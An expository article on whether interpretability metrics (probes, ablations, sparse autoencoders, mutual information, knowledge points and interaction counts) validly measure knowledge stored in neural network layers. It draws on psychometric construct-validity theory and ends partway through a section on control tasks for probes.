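# Construct validity of interpretability metrics for knowledge stored in neural network layers

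## What it means for a metric to measure knowledge in a layer

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind modern language models and image classifiers. Training, not a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine how a network behaves, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it has learned and where. They usually use metrics, such as the accuracy of a small classifier trained to read a fact from one part of the network, or how much worse the network's answers get when that part is disabled.

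Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects what its users want to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where scores on an intelligence test, for example, might partly reflect reading speed. In interpretability, part of a network can score high on a metric for some piece of knowledge even though that knowledge is stored elsewhere, doesn't affect the network's behavior, or isn't in the network at all.

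### Layers, weights and activations

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. The model assigned a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle" as the next word. When they added random noise to the model's internal representation of "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. GPT-J therefore has the fact in the sense that it produces the right answer, and that answer depends on the name of the landmark. Neither probability shows where in the network the fact is stored. The example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which reported that particular blocks in the middle of such models can store facts of this kind.

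The computation runs as follows. The model cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that something the model has computed at "Needle" can reach "of". A feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms each token's list separately. A survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes one layer as

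$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the set of lists after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is $h_{\ell-1}$ with the attention part already added. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

The numbers in $h_\ell$ are activations, which depend on the input. The numbers inside $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ are weights, which stay the same for every input once training ends. Replacing "the Space Needle" with "the Eiffel Tower" in a prompt changes activations throughout the network but none of the weights.

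The plus signs in the formula mean that each layer adds its contribution to a running total, called the residual stream. Whatever layer 2 adds is normally still present at layer 20, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. A researcher who finds Seattle in the activations of layer 20 may therefore have learned nothing about layer 20 in particular.

### Three meanings of "the layer stores this fact"

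People who say that a layer stores a fact can mean at least three things. They can mean that the fact is decodable: some reader, such as a classifier, can extract it from the layer's activations. They can mean that the fact is used, in the sense that the network's own output depends on that information in the layer. Or they can mean that the fact is located there, so that one can assign its storage to particular weights. (Stricter, formal criteria for when a network represents something also exist, but most metrics in the literature aim at one of these.)

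A hypothetical six-layer network that answers the Space Needle prompt correctly illustrates how much the three can differ. The feed-forward weights of layer 2 contain the association. When "Space Needle" comes in, they add a pattern of numbers representing Seattle at the token "Needle". The pattern passes unchanged through layer 3, which has nothing to do with landmarks. Attention in layer 4 copies the pattern to the last token, "of", and layers 5 and 6 turn the copy into the word "Seattle". The original pattern remains at "Needle", but nothing after layer 4 depends on it.

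| Where one looks for the Space Needle fact | Decodable | Used | Located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 at "Needle" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Layer 3 at "Needle" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Layer 5 at "Needle" | Yes | No | No |
| Layer 2 on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower | No | No | Yes |

A good classifier would give layers 2, 3 and 5 the same perfect score. Taking that score to mean that the output depends on the information it detects would be right for two of the three layers, while taking it to mean that the layer's weights store the fact would be right for only one. As the last row shows, the weights of layer 2 still store the fact while the network processes a prompt about Paris, but no reading of the activations on that prompt will reveal it.

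*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, classifiers could read the count very accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but overwriting those tokens with activations from another image no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, overwriting the object tokens flipped the answer, although classifiers recovered little about the count from them. The middle-layer result is harder to interpret, because those tokens may carry an intermediate signal that later layers turn into a count, rather than the count itself.

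The same problem arises in studies of the brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

### The instruments

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a layer's activations, such as which city a landmark is in. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a learned number, add up the results and turn the total into a prediction. High accuracy on unseen examples is evidence that the property is decodable, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that it is absent. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) notes that linear probes can miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly.

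Ablation means removing some of a network's activations, or replacing them with something uninformative such as an average, and seeing how the output changes. If an answer such as "Seattle" becomes much less likely, the output depended on those activations.

If ablating a pattern doesn't change the answer, the network may still have been using it. Suppose the imagined network had a spare copy of the fact in layer 6 that switched on only when no city had reached the last token. Ablating the pattern from layer 2 would then leave the answer intact, even though the answer normally came from layer 2. Hu and colleagues report that later parts of real language models partly compensate in this way when researchers ablate attention heads, the units that make up an attention block. They also describe an ablation that misleads in the opposite direction, by making a part seem more important than it is.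 Briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches stops them singing at once because it disturbs other regions downstream, but the birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, with its own activation on each input. In the standard version, training minimises

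$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $\hat h$ is the rewritten activation and $z$ lists how active each latent is, so the first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards leaving most latents at zero. The reason for going to this trouble is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and researchers hope that a latent will respond to just one.

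AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is often used with these tools. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, suppose every Seattle prompt is paired with every other prompt that isn't about Seattle. If a latent is more active on the Seattle prompt in 90% of the pairs, its AUROC for Seattle is 0.9.

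Rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order the same items. The common version, Spearman's $\rho$, replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of items.

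In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that other researchers had designed to tell true statements from false ones, and applied it to layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the prompt told the model to answer deceptively. They then ranked the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder for that layer by how closely each latent's direction lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to small changes in the latent. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.10. Their top-100 lists shared 12 latents, when fewer than one would be expected by chance.

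Ablating the latents on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 per cent.

The ablation result is a bit less striking than it sounds. The latents on both lists were selected partly by sensitivity to small changes, which already measures influence on the output, so ablating them was likely to have a larger effect. When Tiwari and colleagues took the rankings from one half of the data and ran the ablations on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent against 8.5. Latents that only the probe favours therefore still affect the output. But the two rankings overlap little, so the weights of an accurate probe are a poor guide to which parts of a layer the output depends on.

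### Construct validity

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem. They can't observe a person's anxiety directly, so they rely on questionnaires, sweaty palms and the opinions of acquaintances, none of which is the anxiety itself. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such an unobservable attribute a construct and asked how anyone could show that a test measures it.

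Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of laws that tie it to other constructs and to things people can observe. The claim that a test measures the construct therefore yields predictions, which researchers can check to evaluate the test.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of an imaginary test X, which correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. X could measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Only the anxiety interpretation predicts this pattern, and the near-zero correlations are as important as the high ones in supporting it.

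A researcher might propose that a probe's accuracy at layer 3 measures whether the layer stores which city each landmark is in. If so, accuracy should be higher in the trained model than in a copy with random weights, and lower for landmarks whose cities the model gets wrong. Erasing the direction the probe relies on should make "Seattle" less likely after a prompt asking where the Space Needle is, without affecting the model's grammar. Changing the prompt's punctuation shouldn't matter. Any one of these results could have another explanation, but it is hard to think of one that would account for all of them.

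Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a bad test of it. Suppose the researcher erases the probe's direction and the model still answers "Seattle". The probe may have picked up something other than the city. The layer may hold the city without the output depending on it, in which case the theory linking the two is wrong. Or the erasure may have left a second copy of the information behind. The unchanged answer is consistent with all three, and much of the disagreement over interpretability metrics is about which explanation to choose.

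"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) states that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The same applies to interpretability metrics. Probe accuracy can be a good measure of whether a fact is decodable but a bad measure of whether the network uses it, so a probe can only be called valid for a particular inference.

Validity also comes in degrees, and Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could usually express it. Often one can only set bounds on it. If a supposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, then at least 16 per cent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant to creativity.

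Philosophers of measurement still argue about whether a network of predictions is enough for validity. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares Cronbach and Meehl's account with two later ones. On the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, each inference that people draw from a score needs defending. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the score.

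Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for capabilities such as reasoning, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. This objection seems weaker for a single fact. If researchers can add a fact to a network and remove it, they can check whether the score changes accordingly, which is roughly what Borsboom requires.

### Reliability and three kinds of validity

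Psychologists distinguish several checks on a measure, and each has a counterpart for layers.

Reliability is the agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by nearly the same method. If a researcher retrains the Seattle probe from a different random starting point and gets the same accuracy at layer 3, the accuracy is reliable, but it may still measure something other than knowledge in that layer.

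Convergent validity requires agreement between methods that differ as much as possible. A probe and an ablation work very differently, so if both single out layers 2 to 4 as the place where the landmark's city matters, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two probes.

A measure has discriminant validity if its results differ from those of measures of other things. If a metric ranks the layers in the same order for "knows the city of the landmark" and "knows how many words the prompt has", it is probably picking up some general property of the layers, such as the size of their activations.

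Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, insisted on testing for agreement and disagreement together, by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. In one data set, for example, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The scores mostly reflected the method, so someone who saw only the 0.74 might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

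Probes can fail in the same way, since two probes that use the same prompts may agree because both respond to the prompts' format. AI researchers have begun to adopt the design. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies it to 56 benchmarks, testing whether benchmarks presented as tests of the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks presented as tests of different concepts.

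Criterion validity is the correlation between a measure and an outcome that people accept as the standard. For example, a researcher who wants a model to answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is must choose which layer to edit. The criterion is then the success of the edit, and a localisation metric has criterion validity for that purpose if edits work best in the layers where it gives high scores.

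A network could hold a fact and still give a different answer, for instance because it has been prompted to lie, so the model's behaviour should not be treated as the criterion for knowledge in general. Cronbach and Meehl recognized that a criterion can be worse than the test it is used to judge. For example, people first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt, and later trusted the readings over the feeling.

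### Working without the right answers

It is hard to check a metric against what a layer actually stores. Every weight in GPT-J is available to read, but the weights aren't labeled with what they represent. Barez and colleagues note that developers choose how a model learns, not what it learns. One concept can also involve many neurons, and one neuron can take part in many concepts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes the lack of reliable ground truth as a persistent bottleneck for the whole field.

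Studies that test interpretability metrics get around this with three kinds of substitute for the right answers.

A null baseline is the score a metric gives when the thing it is meant to measure is absent. For example, in 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions.

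*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests BERT, an older language model, on 300 sentences from film reviews after setting all its weights at random. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the answer better than chance. Random weights contain nothing learned about film reviews, but they preserve some information about the input words, which is presumably what the probe picked up. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the spurious correlations. Other effects are well above chance but no larger than a random network would typically produce, and detecting these requires comparison with a random network. A null baseline can refute a claim but can't establish one, because a score well above the baseline shows that training added something without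 showing what.

Interventions change the activations or the weights to see whether the output changes as predicted. They are the natural way to test whether a network uses information, but the problem with spare copies still applies. They are weaker evidence of where the information is stored. In the imagined network, ablating "Needle" at either layer 2 or layer 3 removes the answer, although layer 3 stores nothing about landmarks.

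Planted knowledge is the closest thing researchers have to a known correct answer for testing a metric. They put a fact, a rule or a feature into a network or a synthetic data set, then see whether the metric finds it. How good the test is depends on how they plant the knowledge. If they fine-tune a model on an invented fact, they know the fact is somewhere in the network, and if they restrict the training to chosen weights, they also know where.

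*Sparse Transformer* takes a related approach. It uses 35 models trained on ordinary text and designed to have known, interpretable units at every layer, so the output of a sparse autoencoder can be compared with those units. Earlier attempts mostly relied on toy models doing hand-made tasks, which don't process natural language. The standing objection to all these approaches is that a metric may detect what researchers have planted but miss what ordinary training produces.

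## Counting the knowledge in a layer

Probes and ablations test for one property at a time. Some researchers have instead tried to measure the total knowledge in a layer, to compare layers or whole networks without deciding in advance what to look for. The oldest of these attempts uses a quantity from information theory.

### Mutual information

The mutual information of two variables is the average number of bits that one of them reveals about the other:

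$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

Here $H(X)$, the entropy of $X$, is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify $X$, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the number still needed once $Y$ is known. Suppose a prompt names one of eight equally likely landmarks, two in each of four cities. Identifying the landmark takes three bits and identifying the city takes two. Since the landmark determines the city, their mutual information is two bits.

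The data-processing inequality is the rule that processing can lose information but never add any. A network computes each layer from the one before, so if $X$ is the input, $Y$ the right answer and $T_1,\dots,T_k$ the layers, then

$$I(T_j;Y)\le I(T_i;Y)\le I(X;Y)\quad\text{whenever } i<j.$$

No layer can carry more information about the answer than the input does, and no later layer can carry more than an earlier one. (This holds for whole layers. The activations at a single token can gain information when attention brings it over from other tokens.)

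This is a serious problem for using mutual information to measure knowledge. In the landmark example, the words "Space Needle" already carry both bits about the city. When the feed-forward block in layer 2 looks up the association and adds "Seattle" to the activations, the mutual information stays at two bits. A network with random weights would also score two bits, provided it gave each landmark a different pattern of activations. So mutual information doesn't distinguish a network that stores the Space Needle's location from one that has only received its name as input.

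### The dispute over compression

Mutual information first became popular in this field as a way of describing training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks with up to seven hidden layers to sort 4,096 patterns of twelve binary inputs into two classes. To estimate the mutual information, they divided the range of each neuron's output, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as the same. The layers gained information about the class in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called compression. They attributed compression to the randomness of the training procedure and believed that it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

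*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) reproduced the result and then changed the function each neuron applies to its total input. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. The compression disappeared with ReLU, a more common function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The paper explained the difference using a single neuron. As the neuron's weight grows during training, tanh maps nearly every input close to −1 or 1. Nearly all the outputs then fall in the two outermost bins, so the binned output carries only about one bit of information. Training without the random element produced a similar amount of compression, so the randomness wasn't the main cause.

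If a network adds no noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and a layer's activations is generally infinite. Researchers get a finite number only by adding bins or noise that the network doesn't have, and different bins give different numbers. Saxe and colleagues described a family of linear networks that all compute the same function but differ in their mutual information with the input.

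The argument continued in 2019, when *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* reported compression after all, using estimators that adjust to the activations. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided the estimation problem by analysing quantized networks, whose activations take only a limited number of values, so the mutual information can be calculated exactly. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) accepted that the binned values in the original work don't correspond to the true ones.

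Mutual information works better when researchers use it to measure what a layer encodes about something specific. Saxe and colleagues also trained a network on inputs that they had divided into task-relevant and task-irrelevant parts. During training, the hidden layer's information about the irrelevant part fell, as one would hope, even though its information about the whole input rose. This was a small test on structure that the researchers had built into the inputs, and the measure worked only because they already knew which part to examine.

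### What BERT adds to a sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the same reasoning to language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that probing is naturally understood as estimating the mutual information between a model's activations and a linguistic property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and showed that this makes probing look rather pointless. If BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations, which is a mild assumption, a sentence can in principle be recovered from its activations, which therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

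Researchers can still measure the gain over a simpler description of the input. Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever its context. In English, the part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. A classifier using BERT's activations left 0.23 of those bits unexplained, and one using fastText left 0.39, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. On labelling the grammatical relation between two words, a task that depends more on context, BERT did better in all eleven, but never by more than about 12 per cent.

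The gain depends heavily on the baseline. Against a description that identifies each word and does nothing else, BERT's gain on grammatical relations was 19.9 per cent in English and 33.7 per cent in Tamil. In theory this should be impossible. FastText derives its numbers from the word, so it can't hold more information than the word's identity does, and a gain over the identity can't be larger than a gain over fastText. The likely explanation is that a classifier with limited training data can do little with the bare identity of a word it has never seen, whereas fastText gives it something to generalize from. In other words, the estimates reflect how easy the information is to use as well as how much of it there is. Pimentel and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and urged the field to define "ease of extraction", which they didn't attempt themselves. (How powerful a classifier to use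 for this is a question in its own right.)

### Knowledge points

In *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried to count pieces of knowledge rather than bits. They wanted to know why a student network often learns better by imitating a teacher network than from labelled data alone. They hypothesised that the student ends up with more knowledge in its layers when it learns by imitation.

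Their method estimates which parts of an image a layer has discarded:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and choose a layer.
2. Add random noise to the image, with a separate strength $\sigma_i$ for each cell.
3. Make the noise as strong as possible overall while keeping the layer's activations close to what they were for the clean image.
4. Compute $H_i=\log\sigma_i+\tfrac12\log(2\pi e)$ for each cell. This is the entropy of the noise, and a high value means that the cell can change a lot without affecting the layer much.
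5. Average $H_i$ over the cells in the background of the picture, and count every cell whose $H_i$ is lower than that average by more than a threshold $b$.

Each cell that passes the threshold is one unit of knowledge. The 2020 paper calls these units visual concepts, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) renamed them knowledge points in *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*. The threshold was 0.2 for most networks and 0.25 for AlexNet, an older and shallower one. With natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.2 means that a cell counts if it tolerates less than about 82 per cent of the noise that a typical background cell does.

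A knowledge point is a patch of a picture to which the layer is fairly sensitive. A bird's head that covers six cells can count as six points, and it would count as more on a finer grid. The procedure does not establish what the network knows about the head.

Cheng and colleagues compared teachers, students and baseline networks that had the same design as the students but learned from the labelled data. On photographs of birds, one layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, averaged 34.0 foreground points in the teacher, 29.6 in the student and 22.5 in the baseline. The student also seemed to learn more directly. In a second comparison on the same photographs, with a teacher trained beforehand on a much larger collection of images, 66 per cent of the foreground points that the student had at any stage of training remained at the end, compared with 50 per cent for the baseline.

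Not every comparison came out this way. In ResNet-152, a much deeper network, the student had slightly fewer foreground points than the baseline in all three layers tested on the bird images. On a second set of images, one layer of VGG-16 had 42.7 points in the student and 38.8 in the teacher. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's higher average entropy in the background. But under their formula, a higher background average makes it easier for a cell to be counted, so by itself it should have raised the teacher's score. Whatever the explanation, the foreground count can change with how the layer processes the background.

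In the 2022 paper, the researchers multiplied the weights of one layer by four and divided those of the next layer by four, which changes the size of the activations in between but not what the network computes. Two established methods for mapping important pixels gave different results after the change, but the knowledge-point method didn't. The researchers also found that networks with a larger share of their knowledge points in the foreground tended to classify birds more accurately. Both results support the metric, but neither compares it with a known amount of knowledge. The 2020 comparisons don't either, since nobody knows how much knowledge the teacher, the student or the baseline contained. They can show at most that the count behaves as the hypothesis about distillation predicts, and the study was meant to test that hypothesis.

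### Interactions

Four years later, several members of the same group proposed counting a different unit, interactions, which are combinations of inputs that jointly affect the network's answer. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) objected that mutual information gives only a total, so it can't identify which knowledge a layer has gained or lost.

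Let $v(T)$ be the network's score for the right answer when only the inputs in the set $T$ are visible and the rest are masked, for example by replacing patches of an image with an average value. The interaction of a set of inputs $S$ is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

For two inputs, this equals $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$, which is what the pair contributes beyond what each input contributes alone. The formula comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi used it in 1963 to calculate what a coalition of players adds. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "take it easy", whose three words mean "calm down" only when all are present.

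The score $v$ is based on the network's answer, which a middle layer does not produce, so Cheng and colleagues train a linear classifier to do the network's task from that layer's activations, leaving the network unchanged. If the classifier gives the right answer a probability $p$, then $v=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. They also shift each score by up to 4 per cent of the difference between the fully visible and fully masked scores, choosing the shifts that minimise the total strength of the interactions. An interaction counts as salient if its strength is more than 5 per cent of that of the strongest one.

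They then compare each layer with the final one. Suppose the combination of a dog's eye and nose has a strength of 0.8 in layer 3 and 0.5 in the final layer. The two layers share 0.5, and the other 0.3 counts as forgotten. If the strength were 0.5 in layer 3 and 0.8 in the final layer, the extra 0.3 would count as new. If the two strengths had opposite signs, the layers would share nothing. The word "new" is a little misleading, because it refers to what layer 3 still lacks compared with the final layer, not to anything layer 3 has added.

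The experiments covered three image classifiers and two versions of BERT. Because the number of combinations doubles with every extra input, the researchers used only 10 patches from each handwritten digit in MNIST, 12 from each small photograph in CIFAR-10, and sentences of 10 words. At the output, an average of about 21.8 interactions were salient for each digit and 45.6 for each photograph, out of roughly 2,000 and 8,000 possible interactions. In most networks, the early and middle layers encoded most of the interactions that the final layer used, along with many that it didn't, and the later layers removed the surplus. On CIFAR-10, however, two of the three image classifiers built up the final set gradually in their middle and later layers, without much surplus. Interactions among a few inputs were more likely than those among many to appear in a second network trained on the same task,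 and small amounts of noise affected them less.

Unlike mutual information, these counts can rise from one layer to the next, because a later layer can put existing information into a form that the linear classifier can use. The counts therefore measure what a linear classifier can decode, which is not necessarily what the network uses. Cheng and colleagues answer this objection by saying that networks do learn redundant features in their middle layers and forget them later, but that answer relies on the same classifiers whose relevance is in doubt. An interaction might disappear at the next layer because the network dropped it, or because that layer's classifier relies on something better.

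### Counting an AND and an OR

Whether the count is meaningful also depends on the kinds of rule it allows. For example, someone could plant one of two simple rules in a network with two inputs. Under an AND rule, the score is 1 if both inputs are visible and 0 otherwise. Under an OR rule, the score is 1 if at least one input is visible and 0 otherwise.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| $v(\varnothing)$ | 0 | 0 |
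| $v(\{1\})$ | 0 | 1 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | 0 | 1 |
| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| $I(\{1\})$ | 0 | 1 |
| $I(\{2\})$ | 0 | 1 |
| $I(\{1,2\})$ | 1 | −1 |

The AND gives one interaction and the OR gives three, although each network contains a single rule. With ten inputs, the OR gives 1,023 interactions, each equal to 1 or −1, while the AND still gives one.

The group's answer is to add a second kind of interaction. The OR interaction uses the same formula with visible and masked inputs swapped and the sign reversed:

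$$I_{\mathrm{or}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(N\setminus T),$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs. On this version the planted OR gives a single interaction of 1, but the planted AND gives three. Cheng and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts, analyse one part with AND interactions and the other with OR interactions, and choose the split that makes the total strength as small as possible. Both planted rules then count as one.

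This fixes the example, but the count still depends on the vocabulary. Suppose the planted rule is that exactly one of the two inputs is visible. The smallest total comes from an OR with coefficient 1 and an AND with coefficient −1, so this one rule counts as two. Adding "exactly one" to the vocabulary would bring the count down to one, but some other rule would then count as more than one. The count is best read as the length of a description in a particular language. It can be useful, but a long description may mean either that the layer holds a lot of knowledge or that the language suits it badly.

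### Tests on planted rules

Ren and colleagues tested AND interactions on functions whose rules they knew. One was $y=x_1x_3+x_3x_4x_5+x_4x_6$, where each input is 0 or 1, which has three true interactions. They measured the overlap between the true interactions and the ones they recovered, with 1 for a perfect match. On functions of this kind, AND interactions scored 1.00 and an older measure, the Shapley interaction index, scored 0.61. They then trained two five-layer networks to reproduce functions built from AND and OR rules. On these networks, AND interactions scored 0.97 and 0.98, and the Shapley interaction index scored 0.87 and 0.90.

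The result for the trained networks is good evidence that the strongest interactions are the right ones. It is weaker evidence about counting, because the researchers set the number of interactions the method returned. For a function with three rules, they checked whether the three strongest interactions matched those rules. A method that also reported forty weaker, spurious interactions would have received the same score. The test also used the network's final output, whereas the 2024 study introduced counts for each layer. That study has no experiment with planted knowledge, so its counts rest on the earlier results and on the assumption that a linear classifier measures each layer fairly.

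The group also often argues that the interactions together reproduce the network's score on every masked version of an input, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Ren and colleagues report an error of around $10^{-11}$ for one data set, compared with more than 50 for Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among inputs. But with $n$ input variables there are $2^n$ scores and $2^n$ interactions, and the formula guarantees a perfect match for any function, including an untrained network or a table of random numbers, so only the claim that a few interactions are enough could be false.

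*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) gives a proof of that claim under certain conditions. According to *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), the network must have no interactions among very many inputs, its average confidence must rise as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence must stay fairly stable under masking. The ten-input OR breaks the first condition. The proof also covers only AND interactions, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't extend to the mixture of AND and OR interactions they use.

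*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), the group's most recent paper on the subject, extends the measurements to language models with up to 14 billion parameters. With 9 or 10 inputs at a time, the average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, and the 100 strongest interactions explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in the scores. For comparison, a model that only added up a separate contribution from each of ten words would have ten interactions. The new theoretical argument needs only that the average score rises steadily and smoothly as more inputs become visible, plus a factor for how far positive and negative interactions cancel out, which the researchers measured but didn't derive. Because the argument doesn't depend on what the network has learned, a small count may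 reflect a smooth response to masking more than it reflects knowledge.

The counts also stayed roughly the same across model sizes, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that sparsity is a basic principle of how networks work. A model with 14 billion parameters presumably stores much more knowledge than one with half a billion, so a measure of total knowledge should be higher for the larger model. The counts seem instead to measure how complicated the model's response to one short input is.

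There is better evidence that individual interactions reflect something real. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on the test data and checked which interactions reappeared. Weighted by strength, more than 70 per cent of the single-input effects reappeared, but only about 33 per cent of the six-input ones did. Ren and colleagues had earlier compared pairs of five-layer networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and the overlap in their interactions was between 0.25 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The low figures could mean that the networks learned different things or that the measure is unreliable, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

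None of this assigns knowledge to a place in the network. Zhang and colleagues state that interactions belong to the network as a whole, not to particular neurons. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) comes closer to locating knowledge by applying the same kind of analysis to the network's own parts. It switches on and off the residual branches, which are the blocks that add their output to the running total, and studies how their effects combine. This is closer to ablation because it measures what the blocks contribute to the network's function rather than what a separate classifier can read from them.

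## Reading a property from a layer with a trained classifier

The layer-by-layer interaction counts relied on a linear probe at each layer. Researchers much more often use probes on their own to test whether a layer contains a particular property.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled examples, such as sentences with every word marked by people as a noun, a verb and so on, and saves one layer's activations $h$ at each word. The network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe predicts the label by computing $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$, where $A$ and $b$ are learned in training and softmax turns the results into a probability for each label. A larger probe, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h))$, adds a hidden layer and can learn more complicated rules. The score is the probe's accuracy on sentences outside its training set.

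A probe may get the part of speech right for 97 per cent of words because the layer encodes grammatical categories. It could also get the same score if the layer encodes only which word is present, because the probe can learn from its training sentences that "dog" is a noun.

### Random tags as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate these explanations by giving the probe something to predict that the network can't have learned. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 in the real task, so that "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it appears. A probe can only get these tags right by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define

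$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

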